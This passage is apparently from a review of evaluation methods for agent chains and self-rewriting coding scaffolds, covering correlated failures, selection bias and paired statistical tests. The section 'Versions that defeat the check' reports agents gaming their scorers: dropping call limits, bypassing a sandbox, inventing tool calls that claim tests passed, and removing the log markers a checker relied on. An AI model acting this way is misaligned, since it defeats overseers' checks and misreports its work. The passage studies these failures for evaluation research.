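| Every task that defeats one agent defeats exactly two | 55% |

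The agents are equally accurate in every row, so testing them one at a time cannot distinguish a vote that gets every task right from one that is less accurate than any single agent. The tester has to record which tasks each agent fails. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, state the exact condition: the vote is right on every task only if fewer than half of the agents fail on each one.

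Thirty coding agents, all based on two Claude models, attempted 55 real software problems, and their failures often overlapped. At least half of the agents failed on each of 23 problems (42%), which counts as a failure for a majority vote, and all 30 failed on some problems. The average agent failed on 35.6%, so the vote did no better than a typical agent, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

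If each agent had failed independently on 35.6% of the problems, at least half of the agents would have failed on only about four of the 55. The agents therefore share many failures, but this does not prove that the shared model is the cause, because some problems are hard for any agent. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to add agents from other developers and see whether they solve the problems that the Claude agents failed. Zhang, Cui and colleagues found that mixing different models made debate more useful.

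### One agent's answer in another's prompt

In a chain of agents, each agent's output becomes the next one's input, so the agents can interact strongly even when they have little in common. Reitich gave 500 arithmetic problems to two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. Each model attempted every problem alone, then again with the other model's worked solution in its prompt.

| Model that answers | Solution in its prompt | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the solution | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted |
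|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Mistral's | 83.8% | 67.4% | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 |
| Mistral | Llama 3.2's | 34.6% | 85.2% | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 |

The same two models lost 16.4 points in one order and gained 50.6 in the other, so a test of "Llama 3.2 with a helper" also tests the helper. The gain is less impressive than it looks, because Llama 3.2 alone scores 83.8%. The two-model chain beats that by only 1.4 points, or seven problems, and needs an extra model call for each problem.

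Extra material can also damage work that was already finished. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 Python programs that had passed their tests, it broke 28 of them, as described earlier. When its prompt also included material from Mistral about the same task, it broke 100. Of the programs that broke, 83 failed only with the extra material and 11 only without it. Reitich did not revise the 603 programs that had failed at first. Mistral's material might have helped with those, but 100 of them would have had to be repaired to make up for the damage.

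An agent that selects among other agents' answers can be just as sensitive to its input. In another test, Llama 3.2 wrote four answers to each of 200 school mathematics problems, and Qwen 2.5 picked one. Qwen chose the first answer on the list 79% of the time. After Reitich shuffled the lists, it still chose whichever answer came first 67.5% of the time, but chose the answer that had originally been first only 28% of the time. Accuracy fell only from 79.5% to 77.0%, so a tester who looked at accuracy alone would not have noticed that many of Qwen's choices depended on the order of the answers.

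### Do the measured steps predict the chain?

Suppose a tester knows the correction rate c and the corruption rate γ for each of two steps. If the second step treats all right answers alike and all wrong answers alike, the rates combine. An answer that is wrong at the start ends up right with probability

c1·(1 − γ2) + (1 − c1)·c2

and an answer that is right at the start ends up right with probability

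(1 − γ1)·(1 − γ2) + γ1·c2

In each formula, the first term covers answers that are correct after step 1 and stay correct after step 2, and the second covers answers that are wrong after step 1 but that step 2 corrects.

A step's success rate when tested alone may not predict its success rate in a chain if the step before it changes the mix of errors. Suppose 60 answers are wrong, 50 through careless slips and 10 through misunderstanding, and each of two critics repairs 80% of the slips it receives and none of the misunderstandings. Tested alone, each critic repairs 40 of the 60 errors, or two thirds. In a chain, the first critic leaves 10 slips and 10 misunderstandings. The second then repairs only 8 of those 20 errors, not the 13 or so expected from its rate when tested alone.

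Reitich tested the formulas on a chain of three steps. Mistral solved a problem, then solved it again with Llama 3.2's solution in its prompt, and Qwen 2.5 checked the result and replaced it if necessary. The test used three sets of 600 problems, each with arithmetic at five levels of difficulty and pairs of linear equations. It was fairly lenient, because Reitich measured the last step on answers that had already been through the previous step, so the critics' problem could not arise in its worst form.

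Within each set, the combined rates came close to the directly measured ones on average, but in one group of problems a probability was off by 13 percentage points. Reitich also notes that reproducing a set's final accuracy by multiplying through the rates from that same set proves almost nothing, though it looks convincing, because the arithmetic guarantees a match. The informative comparisons are between answers with different starting points or between different sets of problems.

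For the second kind of comparison, Reitich estimated the rates on two sets and predicted the chain's accuracy on the third. The table shows the actual accuracy minus the predicted accuracy, in percentage points, for one such test. The first error column uses the same rates for all problems, and the second uses separate rates for each group.

| Problems (100 in each group) | One set of rates | Separate rates |
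|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, level 1 | +3.7 | +1.9 |
| Arithmetic, level 2 | +6.5 | −1.9 |
| Arithmetic, level 3 | +4.5 | +1.2 |
| Arithmetic, level 4 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| Arithmetic, level 5 | −10.7 | −6.2 |
| Pairs of linear equations | −12.1 | −1.7 |

With one set of rates, the forecast was too low for the easier arithmetic and far too high for the hardest arithmetic and the equations. Separate rates reduced the error in every group, although with only 100 problems in each, an error of a few points could be due to chance. Across all 600 problems, the errors in the first column nearly cancel, averaging −0.7 points. A tester who compared only the overall accuracy with the forecast would therefore have concluded that the rates for the individual steps predict the combined result almost perfectly.

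## How can a system that rewrites its own scaffold be evaluated?

Reitich could forecast a chain of models from its parts because each part worked the same way in every run. When a system rewrites its own prompts, tools or control code, the parts change, and measurements of one version may not hold for the next. An evaluator needs to find out how good the final version is and whether the rewriting procedure produces real improvements or only high scores.

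### Propose, score, keep or discard

Most of these systems leave the model's weights alone and repeat four steps:

1. The system picks an existing version of its scaffold and proposes a change to the prompts, tools or code, often after reading records of failed tasks.
2. It carries out the change, which produces a new version.
3. The new version attempts a set of tasks, and a program scores the results.
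4. A fixed rule keeps or discards the new version and picks the next one to modify.

The coding agent might find in its logs that it rewrites a whole file to change one line, and then write itself a tool that replaces single lines. If the old version fixed 30 of 60 bugs and the new one fixes 33, the rule is to keep the tool. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would first need a proof that the tool helps. The coding agent needs only a higher score, so if the scoring is faulty, changes that don't help can enter the scaffold.

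Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, introduced this approach for language models. They began with a short program, the improver, which takes a piece of code and a scoring function, asks a model for several better versions of the code, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is itself a piece of code, so they ran it on itself:

I(t) = the result of running I(t−1) on the code of I(t−1)

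Each improver was given solutions to an ordinary task to improve, and its score was the average score of the resulting solutions. The task was to predict the labels of ten-bit strings. Each label depended on whether a hidden subset of the bits contained an odd number of ones, and some of the example labels were wrong.

The average score on 50 new instances of the task rose over the first three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model. Only 3 of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but wrote faulty code for them, and that faulty improver was then used to produce the next one.

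The researchers also tested one of the better GPT-4 improvers on five tasks not used in the search. It beat the original improver on all five, by 1.5 percentage points on an assignment problem and 53.9 points on a form of Boolean satisfiability. The model was not shown the bit-string task while it was rewriting the improver, which may help explain why its changes also worked on other tasks.

### An archive of versions

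STOP keeps one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite can spoil every later round. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an archive of versions instead. The search starts with one coding agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that can run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files. In each iteration, a search program separate from the agents' own code picks a parent from the archive. A version is more likely to be picked if it has a higher score and fewer working children, but every version keeps some chance. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.

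Scoring happens in stages to save money. Each new version first attempts 10 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which shows whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts another 50. It attempts 140 more if it solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two. The archive keeps every version that runs and can still edit code, including those that score worse than their parents.

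After 80 iterations, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The system had added tools to its scaffold for viewing selected lines and replacing exact strings. It had also started to make several attempts at each task and have a model choose the best. Making several attempts uses more model calls per task, so part of the gain may come from extra computation.

Zhang and colleagues ran two ablations. In one, the original agent wrote every change, so improved versions never helped to write later ones. Scores rose early and then levelled off. In the other, the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version, and it made very little progress on SWE-bench. Both results favour the full design. But a single run takes about two weeks, so it is hard to repeat these comparisons often enough to see how much the results vary by chance.

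The system cannot rewrite the archive, the rule for picking parents or the scoring program. Chen and colleagues divide the field mainly by whether a system can change its evaluator. Bounded self-refinement works against a fixed outside evaluator, while open-ended self-improvement can also change the evaluator. With a fixed evaluator, testers can directly compare scores from iteration 5 and iteration 75.

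### Which version to build on

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that a version with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) is instead based on the observation that a version's present score is a poor guide to the quality of its descendants. It rates a version by the performance of its clade, the family of versions descended from it. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this clade measure could simulate the Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate the value from descendants it has already built and scored, which a new version does not yet have.

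The earlier experiments give some support to this observation. Two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A rule that discarded every agent scoring below its parent would have ended this lineage at iteration 4. Zelikman and colleagues also note that an improver can get better at ordinary tasks without getting better at improving itself.

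A search can be limited to part of the program. *GEPA* (2025) describes a method that rewrites only prompts. A model reads records of the system's attempts, including its reasoning and tool results, and describes in words what went wrong. It then proposes a new prompt and tests it. The method keeps a Pareto frontier of prompts, where a prompt stays unless another does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A prompt that is mediocre on average can therefore survive because it solves a problem that the others fail, and later prompts can combine lessons from several prompts. GEPA beat MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimiser at the time, by 12% in accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest.

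Live-SWE-agent (2025) changes its scaffold during a task. It starts with little more than a shell and writes new tools as it needs them. If the scaffold discards those tools when the task ends, each task is a separate trial of the same starting agent, and an ordinary benchmark score is valid. If the tools carry over, the score depends on the order of the tasks, and the tester has to decide at what point to measure the agent.

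### The luckiest of eighty

Suppose a search produces 80 versions and none of its changes makes any difference. Every version truly solves 50% of tasks, and each attempt at a task is an independent coin toss. On 60 tasks, the standard deviation of a version's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

The highest of 80 such scores averages about 2.4 standard deviations above the true value, or about 66%. A report that gave only the first and best scores would show a rise from about 50% to 66% even if the system had not improved. This selection bias grows with the number of versions and shrinks as the number of tasks increases.

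| Versions compared | Tasks for each version | Expected best score when all truly solve 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50% |
| 10 | 60 | 60% |
| 80 | 60 | 66% |
| 80 | 200 | 59% |
| 80 | 500 | 55% |

Real searches usually score every version on the same tasks, which reduces this kind of luck. If every version always solves 20 of the 60 tasks, never solves another 20 and solves each of the rest half the time, only the last 20 add randomness. The best score among 80 versions would then be about 59% on average.

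Noise also causes errors during the search. Suppose the rule scores parent and child afresh on 60 tasks and keeps the child if it scores higher. A change with no effect would pass about 46% of the time, while a change that truly raised the success rate from 50% to 55% would pass only about 68% of the time. An archive reduces the harm from rejecting real improvements, because the rejected versions remain available.

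The simplest remedy is to score the winner again on tasks that were not used to choose it. The larger test in the Darwin Gödel Machine only partly does this, because its 200 tasks include the 60 from the earlier stages. In the coin-toss example, a winner that scored 66% on the first 60 tasks and 50% on the 140 new ones would score about 55% overall. Counting only the 140 new tasks would remove the bias, as long as the tester did not then pick the best of several finalists.

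Luck cannot explain the system's main result. If all 80 versions had a true success rate of 20%, the best would have scored about 33% on 60 tasks and about 24% on 200, far below the reported 50.0%. But luck visibly inflated the score in a second experiment on Polyglot, a set of programming problems in several languages. On the 50 tasks used in the search, the score rose from 14.0% for the first version to 38.0% for the best. When Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on the full benchmark, the first scored 14.2% and the best scored 30.7%. The first version's score barely changed, but the best version's fell by more than 7 points, which removed almost a third of the apparent gain. Even 30.7% is slightly too high, because the full benchmark includes the 50 search tasks.

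### New tasks and new models

Repeating the test on the same tasks would remove luck, but it would not show whether a version is good at those tasks and little else. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared scores during development with scores on hidden cases when a coding agent builds or improves another agent. In the building tasks, the coding agent could test its work on two example cases, and the researchers then tried the finished agent on six hidden ones. Runs that ended development with a score of at least 90 out of 100 averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. Some of the finished agents handled only what the examples showed, and others contained code that looked complete but did nothing when run.

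In five other tasks, the coding agent had to improve a working agent, and the researchers kept the version with the highest development score. Only 13 of 25 runs beat the original agent on new cases, about as many as chance would produce if the changes had made no difference.

In one of two tests of their best agent, Zhang and colleagues replaced its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with other models. On 200 SWE-bench tasks, o3-mini scored 23.0% in the original scaffold and 33.0% in the evolved one, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% and 59.5%. The evolved scaffold was therefore not just tuned to the quirks of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the tasks came from the same pool as those used in the search, so the scaffold could still have been fitted to that pool.

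The second test ran each evolved agent on a different benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2%. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the original agent's 20.0%. With about 200 tasks, a gap of 4.5 points could easily be due to chance, so the evidence for transfer is much stronger from SWE-bench to Polyglot than from Polyglot to SWE-bench.

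A newer comparison is less favourable to searches guided by scores. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a method that runs no benchmark tasks during the search. In each generation, a model reads the agent's code and proposes seven changes. The system implements each change in its own copy of the parent agent, and simple scripts check that the copies compile and run. The model then compares the code of the working copies and writes a single descendant that combines the compatible changes.

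The researchers started ELITE and both Gödel machines from the same agent, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. The Gödel machines guided their search with 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The other two benchmarks were new to all three systems. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
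| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| ELITE, but keeping the top scorer of the seven | 91.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 |

The Gödel machines had an advantage in the first column because they had searched on those 60 tasks, yet ELITE came within 3 points of them. On the new benchmarks, both Gödel machines scored within about a point of the starting agent. The last row shows the same pattern within one method. Replacing the combining step with a rule that kept the highest scorer on 30 Pro tasks raised the Pro score by 6 points but lowered both transfer scores.

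The last row comes from a single run, while the scores for the evolved agents above it are averages of three. The transfer tests were also small. Every single-run score on them is a multiple of 2%, which is what 50 tasks would produce, so a gap of a few points means little. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the Darwin Gödel Machine did gain 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, but nothing on Polyglot. In the 2025 experiment, by contrast, the evolved agent doubled the Polyglot score. A newer model may gain less from basic fixes such as a better editing tool, although ELITE's gains show there was still room to improve.

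ELITE also took less time, averaging 4.9 hours compared with 43.2 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 15.7 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. In one run with Claude Opus 5.5, a strong recent model, and mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, the method raised the success rate from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro and by 8 and 6 points on the two transfer benchmarks.

However, only the search is "evaluation-free". Ren and colleagues needed ordinary benchmarks to find out whether ELITE had worked, and a developer would need them before using its output. In one run, the agent got worse after two of the five updates the system accepted. One of the first seven copies solved only 3.3% of the tasks. Without the scripts that check whether a version runs, the final agents averaged 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, slightly below the starting agent.

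If a system changes its weights as well as its scaffold, testers can separate their effects by pairing each new part with the old version of the other. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization*, alternated between rewriting the scaffold of a Qwen model and training the model inside it. On SWE-bench Verified, the original pair solved 61.0% of tasks. The new scaffold with the old weights solved 64.5%, the old scaffold with the new weights 64.4%, and the two new parts together 69.5%. The combined gain of 8.5 points is larger than the 6.9-point sum of the separate gains, so each part had adapted somewhat to the other.

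Wei and colleagues also report a search that used Python tasks and changed only the scaffold. It gained 4.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is all Python, but only 0.1 points on a benchmark that covers nine other languages. Alternating the two kinds of change gained 5.5 points on those languages.

### Versions that defeat the check

A search that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep a version that exploits a fault in the scoring. Unlike in-context reward hacking, which affects the text of one run, a change to the scaffold passes to every later version. This happened in STOP, whose first scoring program counted correct predictions and divided by the number of labels. One rewritten improver produced predictions in an array of the wrong shape, so the program miscounted the matches and reported an accuracy above 1000%.

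Other faults were harder to notice than an impossible score. The original improver contained written limits on how often it could call the model. GPT-4 often left these out when it rewrote the code, describing this as a simplification. Where nothing else enforced the limits, versions that ignored them scored higher, so the search tended to select those versions. In a separate test of 10,000 rewrites, GPT-4 removed or bypassed a sandbox, a barrier that restricts what a program can do, in 0.42% of cases. Adding a warning did not lower the rate.

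Zhang and colleagues found a clearer case when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a specific fault. With a very long context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result as plain text, such as a report that all tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, they made the agent's code put special markers in the log around every real tool call. If the model's own text contained the markers, the model was imitating a call. Each version of the agent could score up to 2.0 on this check, averaged over three tasks.

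In 150 iterations, one version scored 1.67 by improving its logs and filtering out invented tool calls. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes by replacing the markers the check looked for with a different log format, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool calls, but it no longer had markers to imitate, so the check didn't detect them.

The checking program was hidden from the agent, and Zhang and colleagues report that cheating was more common when it was visible. Hiding the program did not prevent the cheating entirely, because the program relied on markers written by code that the agent could edit. The checker's evidence therefore needs as much protection as the checker itself. For example, software outside the agent could record the tool calls. The archive helped diagnose the cheating because it stores every change, so a person can read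 the edit that caused a sudden jump in score.

Faults in the benchmark have a similar effect, even when the agent cannot alter it. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had filtered out unsolvable tasks, but OpenAI's February 2026 audit found many flawed tests in it. A test that rejects correct solutions lowers the score of every version of the agent that solves the task properly. A long search may then favour versions that write code in whatever form the faulty tests accept, and only evaluating them on other tasks would expose this.

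### Do the gains have to run out?

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ask whether a system that keeps revising its work must eventually level off. Let V be the quality of the current result, let B be the highest quality that any reachable change could produce, and suppose that each round t raises the expected quality by at least g(t). Then

g(1) + g(2) + … + g(T) ≤ B − V(0)

because the total gain cannot exceed the room available at the start. If V starts at 0.20 and B is 0.70, at most ten rounds can gain 0.05 or more. As the number of rounds grows, the gains must therefore shrink towards zero. This part is proved, and the researchers also checked the algebra with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

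Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that if the set of changes a system can reach stays fixed, so does the ceiling on its ability. An agent that writes its own tools may enlarge that set without any change to the model. For example, it might write a script that runs one test in isolation, which lets it check repairs it couldn't check before. They conclude that an auditor who looks only for changes to the weights could miss a growing ability, and should track changes to the scaffold too.

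This conclusion depends on two stated assumptions. The researchers assume that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of reachable changes while the weights stay fixed, and that each set of weights has a final ceiling that no scaffold the model can build would exceed. If both hold, a system with a fixed model must eventually level off, but its gains could speed up or come in bursts before then. Only new weights or a new architecture would raise the final ceiling.

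The proof supports fewer conclusions about benchmark curves than it may seem to. Because no score can pass 100%, gains on a benchmark must eventually shrink even if the set of reachable changes keeps growing, so a flattening curve is not evidence that the set is fixed. The proof also doesn't establish when gains will shrink. A system could gain nothing for 50 rounds and then improve sharply, as long as its total gain stayed within the limit.

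The Darwin Gödel Machine might look like proof of the first assumption, since its score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% with the same model. But some of the newly solved tasks may already have been within reach of the original agent if it had made more attempts. To separate the two possibilities, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that keeps the model fixed and compares four scaffolds:

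- no tools
- the ability to run tests
- the ability to run tests and search the code
- all of these, plus the ability to write new tools and keep them for later rounds

Every agent would work on the same tasks for the same number of rounds, even after solving a task. The testers would record the average gain per round and pass@k. If the hypothesis is right, gains should shrink under each of the first three scaffolds, and pass@k should level off at a higher value when a scaffold extends the model's reach. Pass@k could rise again after leveling off during a run only under the fourth scaffold. If pass@k were the same for all four, the scaffolds would not have extended the model's reach, and checking the weights alone would have missed nothing on those tasks.

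The researchers have not run this experiment, and its result could be hard to interpret. Suppose a scaffold raises the chance of solving some tasks from 0.1% to 5% per attempt. The system could already solve these tasks occasionally, but pass@10 would rise from about 1% to about 40%, which would look like a new ability. To tell the difference, testers would have to raise k, the number of attempts per task, into the thousands when the chance of success is as low as 0.1%.

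## How should a test of a loop be designed?

Most developers want to know whether a model solves more tasks with a loop than without one. A good test has to separate the loop's effect from the effects of luck, the extra computation the loop uses and any help that a deployed system would not have.

### A worked test

Suppose a tester has 500 tasks with short answers. A model answers each task once, a second model comments on the answer, and the first model revises it. The first answers are right on 350 tasks and the revised answers on 375. The tester scores both versions by the same rule and logs the results task by task, which gives four counts: tasks right both times, wrong both times, right only before revision, and right only after it.

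| | Right after the loop | Wrong after the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 330 | 20 |
| Wrong at first | 45 | 105 |

The loop made 45 corrections and 20 corruptions, a net gain of 25 tasks or 5 percentage points. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether such a gain could easily be luck. It ignores the 435 tasks whose result did not change. If the loop had no real effect, each of the other 65 would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. The difference between heads and tails in n tosses has a variance of n, so the test squares the difference and divides by n:

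(45 − 20)² / (45 + 20) = 625/65 ≈ 9.6

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and above 9.6 about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002), so luck is an unlikely explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 1.9 to 8.1 percentage points.

A tester who kept only the totals could not do this calculation. Treating 350 and 375 as results from two unrelated samples gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is inconclusive. The totals would also be the same with 100 corrections and 75 corruptions, but McNemar's value would then be only 3.6. The paired log also gives the correction and corruption rates used in the two-rate accounting, here 30% and 5.7%.

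Now suppose the loop uses as much compute as five separate answers. The tester has the model answer each task five times and takes a majority vote, which solves 380 tasks. The loop has beaten a single attempt, but neither the loop nor the vote has been shown to be better than the other. If the loop alone solved 30 tasks and the vote alone solved 35, McNemar's value would be 25/65, or about 0.4, and p would be about 0.5. A difference of 2 points in the loop's favour or 4 in the vote's would still be plausible. On this evidence a developer has no reason to build the loop, but a larger test could change that.

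### Keeping the answer key out of the loop

The loop in this example revises every answer. With oracle feedback from the answer key, it would revise only the wrong ones, so there would be no corruptions. Its score would rise from 375 to 395, and it would appear to beat the vote by 15 tasks, but users would not get the extra 20 successes.

To avoid this error, the tester lets the loop stop by the rule it will use in practice, stores every draft, and scores the drafts afterwards. For a coding agent, tests that a user would have can guide the loop, while separate hidden tests determine the score. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) defines full success as passing both public and hidden tests, although its main results cover only the public ones.

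The answer key can also be wrong. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two small models write test inputs for programming problems, where a good input exposes faulty programs. The expected output came from a single program that the contest site had accepted. By this measure, altering one model's inputs seemed to raise the share of faulty programs detected by 11.6 points on 114 tasks. The gain fell to 2.1 points when the researchers removed every test on which other accepted programs failed or gave a different output. Many of the removed inputs broke the rules of the problem, so programs handled them differently for reasons unrelated to the faults.

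### The same budget, spent more simply

A compute-matched baseline prevents a tester from crediting the loop with gains that any extra computation would bring. An exact match can be hard to arrange because a loop uses different amounts of computation on different tasks. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) solves this by plotting the accuracy of majority voting against the number of tokens generated, then reading off the voting accuracy at each loop's measured token count. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics problems, voting accuracy rose from 70.1% with one answer (297 tokens) to 80.9% with sixteen (4,749 tokens). A loop that used 4,749 tokens and scored 78% would therefore have been less accurate than voting, despite beating a single answer by about 8 points. Self-Refine and Reflexion were both less accurate than voting at the same token count, for models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights.

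The tester also has to decide what "the same budget" means. Counting only generated tokens favours a loop that rereads a long history each round, because it leaves out the tokens the loop reads. Liang and colleagues compared altered inputs with fresh ones, giving each method nine candidate inputs but not the same amount of computation. The fresh inputs did 6.0 to 18.8 points better, but they took three model calls per task, compared with one for the altered inputs.

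Different baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same loop. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) reports that, with equal budgets of generated tokens, debate between agents did no better overall than majority voting but beat a single agent that reasoned at greater length. A loop can sometimes use a budget better than majority voting does. *CoRefine* (2026) describes one that uses the model's confidence signals to decide when to stop. It matched or beat majority voting while averaging 1.4 to 4.8 attempts per problem, whereas the vote always used its full allowance. A vote that stopped as soon as one answer had an unbeatable lead would be a stricter comparison.

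### Blind retries and irrelevant feedback

Even at a matched budget, it is unclear which part of the loop produced a gain. The model had another try, saw its earlier attempt and received some feedback, and any of these could have helped or hurt. Control arms separate these effects. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 short Python tasks. Every arm started from the same first attempts and allowed up to eight retries. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

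| What the model saw when it retried | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Only the original task | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

The smallest model scored 12.2 points higher with feedback than with no retry, but 6.1 points lower than with a blind retry. Showing the test output had no measurable benefit over just saying that the program had failed, at any model size. Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, because models that saw their failed program returned almost the same program in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% of blind retries.

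Every arm stopped when a program passed the scoring tests, so these success rates are higher than a system without those tests would achieve. The comparisons between arms are still fair because every arm had this advantage. The results may not apply to stronger models. Seeing the failed program did less harm as the model's first attempts improved, and at 7B the arms did not clearly differ. Feedback clearly helped GPT-5.6 Sol on the exact-length tasks, where its success was far beyond what repeated drafting could explain.

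An arm with irrelevant feedback helps show whether an effect comes from the feedback's content or its form. A longer prompt or a request to reconsider might change the answer whatever the feedback contains. İşcan therefore requires feedback to outperform attempts made without it, and then a placebo with the same layout but no useful content. On 40 hard programming tasks, with four attempts each, small models passed the public tests on 10 tasks with real error information and on 12 with the placebo.

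Liang and colleagues compared a three-round loop with a placebo that imitated it more closely. In the real loop, the model saw its earlier inputs and which faulty programs each had exposed. The placebo kept the number of rounds, the length of the history and the number of faults detected, but shuffled which input had exposed which fault. The researchers decided in advance that a difference of less than 2 points would not matter. On 138 held-out tasks, one model scored 2.0 points higher with real feedback than with the placebo (95% interval 0.1 to 3.9). The interval excludes zero but extends to both sides of the 2-point threshold, so the result shows neither a useful benefit nor equivalence. For the other model, the difference was 0.3 points.

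Control arms are just as informative when the loop uses a leading model. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) had Claude Opus 5 steer the training of a small model that ranks protein variants. Over six rounds, Claude read the small model's results, changed its settings and influenced which variants were measured next. Zeng and Luo compared this loop with two controls: random changes to the settings, and a single recommendation from Claude kept throughout. Across 36 datasets, they detected no improvement in ranking from the full loop over either control, but their test was not precise enough to establish that the three were equivalent. Claude's changes to the settings did improve the ranking when the variants to measure were chosen at random. They did not run the single-recommendation control in that version, so it is still unclear whether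 repeated feedback helped there.

Each extra arm adds comparisons, and with enough comparisons one will look significant by chance. Holm's correction, which Jiang and colleagues used with exact McNemar tests, allows for this. With four comparisons, the smallest p must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on until one fails. In the worked test, p = 0.002 for the loop against a single attempt would pass the strictest of these thresholds.

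### Variation between runs

A system can score differently on the same tasks when nothing about it has changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

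Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation, because small rounding differences in the computation can still change a token. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens and then slightly different wording. One run searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole folder and fixed the bug.

The number of runs needed to detect a difference depends on the standard deviation between runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% threshold, each system needs about

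15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

runs of the whole benchmark. With the median standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues found, 1.5 points, this gives 9 runs for a 2-point difference and 36 for a 1-point difference. A developer who only wants one good program needs far fewer attempts. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that a few attempts are enough to select a good output, while ranking different agents takes tens of runs.

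Some of the variation between runs can come from the scorer. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which scores agents on how much they speed up programs, re-scored finished programs without calling the model again. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points between independent runs. Differences in scoring the same program accounted for roughly a third of the variance, though three runs are too few for a precise estimate.

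Repeated runs also can't replace a larger set of tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, five times each on 100 tasks. The 95% margins of error were 0.4 to 1.9 points from run-to-run variation and 3.3 to 5.5 points from the choice of tasks. When two systems attempt the same tasks, comparing their results task by task removes part of the uncertainty from task choice, since a hard task tends to be hard for both.

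A tester who runs two systems five times on each of 500 tasks should average each system's runs for each task and then compare the systems task by task. Putting each system's 2,500 runs into McNemar's test as separate results would wrongly treat them as independent. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), about 74% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between problems. This share is called the intraclass correlation, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting it alongside accuracy. At 74%, five runs of one problem give about as much information about success on new problems as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.74), or 1.3, independent results. Treating all the runs as independent made the margins of error about half as wide as they should have been.

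Repeated runs also show how many corrections and corruptions to expect by chance. Suppose the model in the worked test always solves 300 tasks, never solves 100 and solves each of the other 100 half the time. It would solve about 350 tasks in each of two independent attempts, but between them about 25 tasks would go from wrong to right and another 25 from right to wrong. The loop's 20 corruptions would then be no more than resampling produces, so the developer would have no reason to blame the critic for them.

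### Tasks the developer has not used

If the developer tried ten prompts on the 500 tasks and reported the best, selection bias would inflate the score of 375, so the final test needs held-out tasks. Zeng and Luo reserved a quarter of the variants in each dataset for the final test and did not show Claude the results.

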